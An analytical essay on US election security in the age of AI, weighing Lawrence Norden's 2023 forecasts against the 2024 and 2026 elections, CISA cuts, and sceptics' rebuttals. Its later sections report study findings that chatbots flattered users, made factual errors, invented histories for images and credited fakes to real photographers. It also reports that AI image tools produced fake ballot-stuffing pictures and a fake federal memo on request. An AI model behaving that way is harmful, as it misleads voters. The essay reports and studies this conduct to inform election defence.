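Harris and colleagues gave officials tips for spotting a deepfake, such as looking for lips out of sync with the words or shadows in odd places. Such advice dates quickly, but most of their other recommendations would work even against a perfect imitation. They recommended that polling place captains have a number to call when they receive an unusual order, and that colleagues agree on a code word in person and ask for it before discussing anything sensitive by phone. They also recommended multifactor authentication, which limits the damage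 after someone has been deceived. None of these measures is expensive, and the call-back number costs almost nothing.

A .gov address protects voters in a similar way, if they check it and know what it means. According to Jackson and colleagues, only 31 percent of election office websites had one by 2024, up from a quarter the year before. Progress was slow even though Norden and Ramachandran described the addresses as free to register. Jackson and colleagues explained that some offices share a website with the rest of the county, some have no technical staff to make the move, and some would have to repaint government vehicles that carry the old address.

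Paper ballots are the last defence against a break-in. In 2023, the gaps in that defence were mostly in how states checked the ballots. Of the 42 states that required audits after an election, only 33 made workers examine sample ballots by hand instead of using a separate machine. Even a good audit can't help a voter who went to the wrong polling place, but it can keep a successful break-in from changing who wins.

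Getting help to the offices was also a problem. In an April 2023 Brennan Center survey, only 29 percent of local officials knew that CISA would scan their systems for weaknesses. Norden and Ramachandran wanted more states to hire "cyber navigators", specialists who visit local offices and help fix the weaknesses found there. Panditharatne and colleagues later reported that Illinois spends about $1.1 million a year on ten such experts for its 102 counties, and estimated that similar support nationwide would cost about $34 million a year.

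### What came to light in 2024

Panditharatne and colleagues, including Norden, opened their February 2025 report with a list of ways people had used AI in the election. The list does not include AI-written phishing of election workers or the cloned voice of an election official; the New Hampshire robocall imitated a president. They wrote that the worst-case scenarios "did not come to pass", but that some uses of AI might emerge only months or years later.

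The lack of known cases is weak evidence that AI-written phishing didn't happen. A well-written phishing email looks the same whether a person or a language model wrote it, and a clerk who deletes it has no reason to ask. A small office might not notice a successful attack for some time. The lack of cases is somewhat stronger evidence against public impersonation, because a fake county clerk has to reach many voters to do any damage, and by 2024 many journalists were looking for such stories.

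Some people do copy election pages, although they may just want money. The FBI's alert *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (October 2026) describes messages that tell people they aren't registered to vote and send them to a fraudulent state registration page, which collects their details for identity theft. The FBI warned that scammers were using AI to impersonate government bodies, but did not link AI to these pages in particular.

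The deception that came closest to Norden's fears was a video that spread online on October 24, 2024, in which a worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, seemed to open mail ballots and rip up the ones for Trump. The next day ODNI (2024), the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, announced jointly with the FBI and CISA that Russian actors had "manufactured and amplified" it. PhillyVoice's *Fake Bucks County mail-in ballot video was made by 'Russian actors'* (2024) called the clip staged. If so, making it took only a person, a camera and some printed paper, not generative AI.

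Bucks County officials called the video a fake within three hours, according to an Associated Press story carried by CJME. They could prove it easily because the envelopes were the wrong colour (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The video still drew hundreds of thousands of views on X, according to WUSF (2024). A week later, ODNI (2024) attributed another video to Russian influence actors. It showed supposed Haitians who claimed to be voting illegally in several Georgia counties.

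Norden and Ramachandran had described a fake showing ballots being destroyed a year earlier, and the Arizona organisers had made one. They correctly anticipated the lie, but they expected it to be made with AI, and no one has shown that it was. This fits a study by Jon Bateman and Dean Jackson of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by CyberScoop, which found that realism is often not the main reason people believe something, and that repetition and loyalty to a group can matter more.

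Still, AI might have made such a video harder to disprove. The envelopes revealed that the Russian video was fake. Someone who altered genuine footage obtained through a records request, as Norden and Ramachandran feared, would have the right envelopes, the right room and possibly a real employee's face. The county would have to produce the original recording to disprove it, which might take more than three hours.

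### The loss of federal help

Norden's advice assumed that small election offices could get help from the federal government. Harris and colleagues repeatedly told officials to report attacks to CISA or to the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), a CISA-funded network that election offices and suppliers in different states used to warn one another of threats. Norden (2026), in *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden*, said that CISA conducted more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments for local election jurisdictions in 2023 and 2024.

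Federal money was already shrinking by then. Panditharatne and colleagues calculated that in the four years before the 2024 election, states received a quarter of the $805 million in security funding Congress had provided over the previous four. The services lasted until 2025, when the Trump administration cut about 1,000 jobs at CISA and the Department of Homeland Security stopped funding the EI-ISAC. Several secretaries of state said that CISA's live tabletop exercises and penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system to find weaknesses, were unavailable before the 2026 midterms, according to Fortune's *Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go* (2026). Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private testers instead.

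Trust in CISA also fell. In June 2025 hackers got into the Arizona secretary of state's website for candidates and replaced their photographs with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini. Fontes, who had hosted CISA at his exercise eighteen months earlier, put off telling the agency because he had "lost confidence" in it. In *Testimony of Lawrence Norden* (2026), Norden warned that some of these relationships might not recover even if the money came back.

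The Department of Homeland Security disputes this account, saying in its September 2026 election security plan that it has "consistently supported" CISA's services to election officials. Norden gave both statements at forums led by Democrats, and some of the sharpest complaints come from Democratic secretaries of state. A reader might reasonably discount the tone for that reason, but the missing tests and the defunded network are harder to discount. The White House also proposed eliminating CISA's election security program in its 2027 budget, as Nextgov's *Federal drawdown of election support ‘destroyed’ ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026) reported. Congress directed the administration to fund the EI-ISAC again, but in September Padilla and Morelle (2026), the senior Democrats on the two congressional committees that oversee elections, complained that it had not done so.

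States have replaced some of what they lost. By April 2026 at least 13 had bought statewide memberships in a sister network that offers election security support, and former CISA staff had helped start a group that publishes threat analysis. Paper ballots don't depend on CISA, and Norden told Hendrix that virtually everywhere except Louisiana now has a paper record of every vote. But in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75 percent of local officials said their state or local government had given them nothing extra to make up for the cuts, and only 6 percent thought the state and local response had fully closed the gap.

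CISA published its plan 40 days before the midterms. In *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that Arizona still intended to accept federal help on Election Day, but officials thought staff cuts had left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources. In mid-October, CISA and the FBI warned election officials about AI-powered cyberattacks, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). On the eve of the vote, Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that CISA, which had run a war room for state and local officials in 2024, would be largely absent this time.

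## How did his forecasts compare with those of other analysts, and how has he revised them?

Most American specialists in election security agreed with Norden in 2023 that AI would make old threats worse. The main dissenters were researchers who study how people respond to false information. They turned out to be closer to the truth about persuasion in 2024, but they said much less about election offices.

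### Forecasts made before the vote

In November 2023, the American nonprofit Protect Democracy published *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse*, a title that could also summarize Norden's position. Protect Democracy recalled a troll's 2018 tweet that had done little damage and asked whether a realistic AI-generated picture would have made it more effective. CISA took much the same view in a January 2024 note, saying that generative AI would probably not bring new risks to the election but could amplify existing ones.

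This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters were not fully independent of one another. CISA attended the Arizona exercise that the Brennan Center helped to run, and published its note the following month. Bruce Schneier, whom Norden cited for support, was more independent, but his September 2023 forecast was mostly about AI finding loopholes in laws and rules, which the deepfakes and phishing emails of 2024 don't really test.

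Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took the opposing view in August 2024, predicting in IVN's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* that AI misinformation would affect the election less than people feared. He was right, but by then it was a fairly safe prediction. The Atlantic Council observed that October that major news outlets had been lowering expectations of AI's impact since May.

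### Why more and better lies might change little

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a riskier forecast in *Misinformation reloaded?*, arguing that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. The paper came out in October 2023, the same month as Norden and Ramachandran's brief, and examined three of those fears: that AI would produce more false content, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader.

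On quantity, they argued that a false story has no effect on people who never see it. The internet already held far more falsehoods than anyone could read, yet most people saw few of them because they relied on mainstream outlets or paid little attention to news. A small group of strong partisans did most of the reading and sharing of false stories. They looked for stories that suited their existing beliefs and easily found them. If one of these readers had time for ten false stories a day, he would still read ten if AI raised the supply from a thousand to ten thousand.

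They also argue that better quality would not help much. Forgers could already doctor pictures convincingly but often didn't, since a real photograph with a false caption was enough to mislead people. There was little evidence that political messages work much better when campaigns tailor them to particular kinds of people. Tailoring lies also requires good data on each voter, and the campaign still has to get the message to them.

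The argument about quantity has a gap. When more stories are produced, a reader with time for only ten may see more persuasive ones, because the stories that reach him have had to compete with more others. Simon, Altay and Mercier could answer that he was already convinced, which is probably true of most such readers. The argument about tailoring has held up less well, because in later experiments conversations with AI shifted people's political opinions, though voters are still difficult to reach.

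Their argument applies to the parts of Norden's forecast that depend on mass persuasion: floods of text, deepfakes of candidates, and chatbots that adapt to the voter. It doesn't apply to phishing, which works whether or not anyone wants the content. An attacker who writes to a county clerk has already reached the intended audience and needs only one person to open the attachment. Nor does the argument apply to a cloned voice that orders a polling place to stay open, or to a thousand records requests that an office must by law answer.

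Lies about voting procedure fall somewhere in between. The people who got the fake Biden call had not sought it, and voters do want to know where to vote. But the caller also needed a list of phone numbers and a company to carry the calls, which AI did not supply.

The two camps therefore contradicted each other less than their titles suggest. Norden could be wrong about deepfakes and right about county clerks.

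### What analysts found afterwards

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published the most concrete check of the forecasts in December 2024. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. For each case, they asked what the people who made the content were trying to do and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

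Half of the cases (39) involved no intent to deceive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI-made presenters so that the government could not punish them for their reporting. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the deceptive half could have been made cheaply without AI, by hiring an impersonator, a video editor or someone who knew Photoshop.

The database contains only cases that journalists noticed, so the 50 percent figure describes publicised political content, not all uses of AI. A collection like WIRED's would almost certainly miss phishing emails. The cost estimates are for single items. Hiring an impersonator for one robocall is cheap, but hiring people to write ten thousand different letters to election offices is not, and Norden's claim was largely about volume. Dismissing the volume as well requires the argument about limited demand, which again applies to persuasion but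 not to the letters.

Simon and Altay, who co-wrote the 2023 article, reviewed the evidence again in July 2025. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it in 2024. They were assessing their own forecast, as was the R Street Institute, McIsaac's employer, when its *AI and the 2024 Election Series Part IV* described the effects as more benign than people had originally feared.

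But PolitiFact, a fact-checking outlet, came to a similar view. It found that viral falsehoods about vote counting, mail ballots and voting machines played a large part in the election, and that they relied mostly on written posts and out-of-context videos or pictures. One expert told the outlet that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters". The Bucks County video, for example, was apparently made with only a person and some paper.

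Norden and his colleagues also assessed their own forecasts. In their February 2025 report, Panditharatne and colleagues asked whether people had overhyped fears about AI and answered "Yes and no." The "yes" is easy to accept because the worst cases had not happened, while the "no" is based partly on the uses of AI that did occur and partly on what might come next.

In its separate retrospective, the Brennan Center makes the stronger claim that the misuse of AI is "eroding public trust in elections" over time. That is much harder to establish, because politicians had been telling Americans for years that their elections were rigged, and anyone testing the claim would have to separate the effect of deepfakes from the effect of those statements.

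The February 2025 report also attributes the label "first AI election" to other people, though Norden had used it himself in his March 2024 IEEE Spectrum article. In August 2026 he again distanced himself from it, telling Hendrix there had been "a lot of talk" before 2024 about a first AI election. A month later, Norden and Harris (2026) adopted the numbering in their own title, *The Second AI Election*.

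Norden was one of the experts who had warned of AI flooding voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) opens with those warnings.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

People who gave warnings in 2023 can reply to the retrospectives that the harm may have stayed small because people listened. Governments passed laws, companies made promises and election officials trained. The Munich Security Conference partly supports this view. It lists legislation and company self-regulation among the reasons for AI's negligible impact in 2024, along with campaign industry norms, voters' habits and the technology's shortcomings. However, it is not a neutral judge of the companies, since they announced their main pledge at its meeting.

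This reply can fit almost any outcome, because damage from AI would confirm the forecast and a lack of damage could be credited to the warnings. It also explains some threats much better than others. Nobody stopped the deepfakes of Kamala Harris from circulating. Many people saw them, yet they had no measurable effect on the result, so the explanation has to lie with the audience. The reply is more plausible for election offices, where multifactor authentication and paper ballots do block known kinds of attack, but it lacks evidence that anyone attempted AI attacks on those offices.

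The R Street Institute considers it nearly impossible to say how far the penalties in state deepfake laws deterred anyone, because most of the laws are so new. More generally, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) argued in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* that too much data is missing to draw firm conclusions, and pointed to poor disclosure in political advertising as one cause. This uncertainty should make the sceptics a little less confident too.

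AI companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many requests for deceptive election material their tools refused and how many accounts they closed. Many blocked attempts would support the explanation that preparation worked, while few would suggest that not many people were trying. Researchers could also compare state legislative races in states that had deepfake laws with similar races in states that didn't. They could send harmless test phishing emails to election offices, some with recent training and some without, and count how many workers click. The phishing test would be inexpensive and would test the advice Norden gives most often.

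The 2026 midterms offer a rougher test of whether preparation prevented serious harm in 2024. By then the companies' accord had lapsed, CISA had withdrawn much of its help, and AI tools had become far better. If preparation had been holding back serious harm, some of that harm should have appeared in 2026. But states had replaced part of the lost support and kept their paper ballots, so a quiet election would not settle the question. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) warned readers not to mistake the success of 2024 for stability.

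### The 2026 chatbot study

Norden's later research changed his mind about one danger. He and six co-authors wrote *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, which the Brennan Center published in August 2026. He told Hendrix that he had worried chatbots would become a new source of election falsehoods. By his figures, about half of Americans now use chatbots, a quarter daily, and chatbots tend to flatter their users and give way when pressed.

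Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the tests ran between February and August 2026. The team drew on the biographies and social media posts of real election deniers, put false claims to six chatbots, and kept pressing when they disagreed. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, list the six as Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT-4o, Sonar, Grok and DeepSeek. If the list is exact, the ChatGPT model was an old one, released in May 2024.

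Every chatbot rejected every conspiracy theory. "This really surprised me," Norden said. The chatbots often praised the user's patriotism and sympathised with the suspicion before setting out the facts, and he thought this gentle manner more likely to convince people than a scolding. In 2023 he had feared chatbots that would adjust to a voter's mood to keep that person from voting, but here he found a similar skill reassuring.

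The details of the answers were much worse. A third of the answers contained a factual error, a third contained broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these faults. Some errors were minor. For example, Claude correctly explained why bribing a single election worker would not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

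Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. Norden didn't know what chatbots should do if agencies they used to rely on, such as CISA or the Justice Department, began to publish false information. This is a change from 2023, when much of his advice was to send voters and officials to official sources. His worry has some basis. The American Prospect (2026) reported that a White House account had posted a photograph of a Minnesota protester, altered to darken her skin and show her in tears.

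The researchers also asked AI tools to make false evidence of election fraud. Every tool they tested produced some convincing material, including a picture of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. When shown such fakes, most of the chatbots failed to recognise them, even images they had made themselves. Some invented a history for the picture or credited it to a real photographer.

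Simon and Altay could fairly reply that forgers were never limited by their ability to make fakes. Chatbots' failure to recognise fakes is harder to dismiss, because a voter who asks a chatbot about a suspicious picture is already doing what experts recommend, and a confident wrong answer leaves that voter worse off than no answer. Gemini improved after California's labelling law took effect in August, because it began to read the hidden data in images and to indicate what that data could not settle. But in October, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots were not looking for the labels.

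The Brennan Center repeated the image tests that month on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. Its ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. "More willing than ever" is a strong headline when two tools got worse and one got better, though the results are hardly reassuring.

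### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used deepfakes more openly in 2026 than in 2024. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. The National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake in which he appeared to read his old social media posts aloud, with the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a corner. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that a Republican political action committee then spent six figures on advertisements in which a fake Talarico sang a parody song in a dress. The Examiner expected the midterms to be the first American elections in which deepfakes played a significant role, though many people had already said the same about 2024.

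Norden's 2023 warnings were mostly about forgers who hide their identity, but these advertisements came from known political organisations. The committee's video also carried a label of the kind he had proposed, although a viewer could easily miss it.

Campaigns also began to use chatbots to talk to voters. Two days after the election, Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warned that these chatbots could give people false information or make promises the campaign would not endorse. Norden's scenario is similar but more severe, because the chatbot's operator wants the voter to stay home.

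Fewer people turned to general chatbots for election information than one might expect from Norden's figures on daily use. Bode and Groome cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of American adults had done so for the 2026 election. They also cite an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who found that 92 to 95 percent of chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, were mostly accurate. Accuracy was lower in Spanish.

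Eight percent is still about 22 million people. If each of them asked one question about voting procedure and 5 to 8 percent of the answers were wrong, chatbots would have given between one and two million wrong answers. Many of those errors would have been harmless, and some people would have checked elsewhere. Even so, ordinary chatbot mistakes may have misinformed more voters than the New Hampshire robocall reached.

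In the most troubling case, a video that was probably AI-generated made a new false accusation of misconduct against Talarico on October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* linked the video to Russia and reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its false claims.

Hendrix had suggested to Norden in August that chatbots might handle new claims worse than old ones that fact-checkers had already debunked. Norden agreed, but took some hope from how rarely election conspiracy theories change. His reasoning works for stories about rigged voting machines, but not for a new accusation against a candidate two weeks before the vote.
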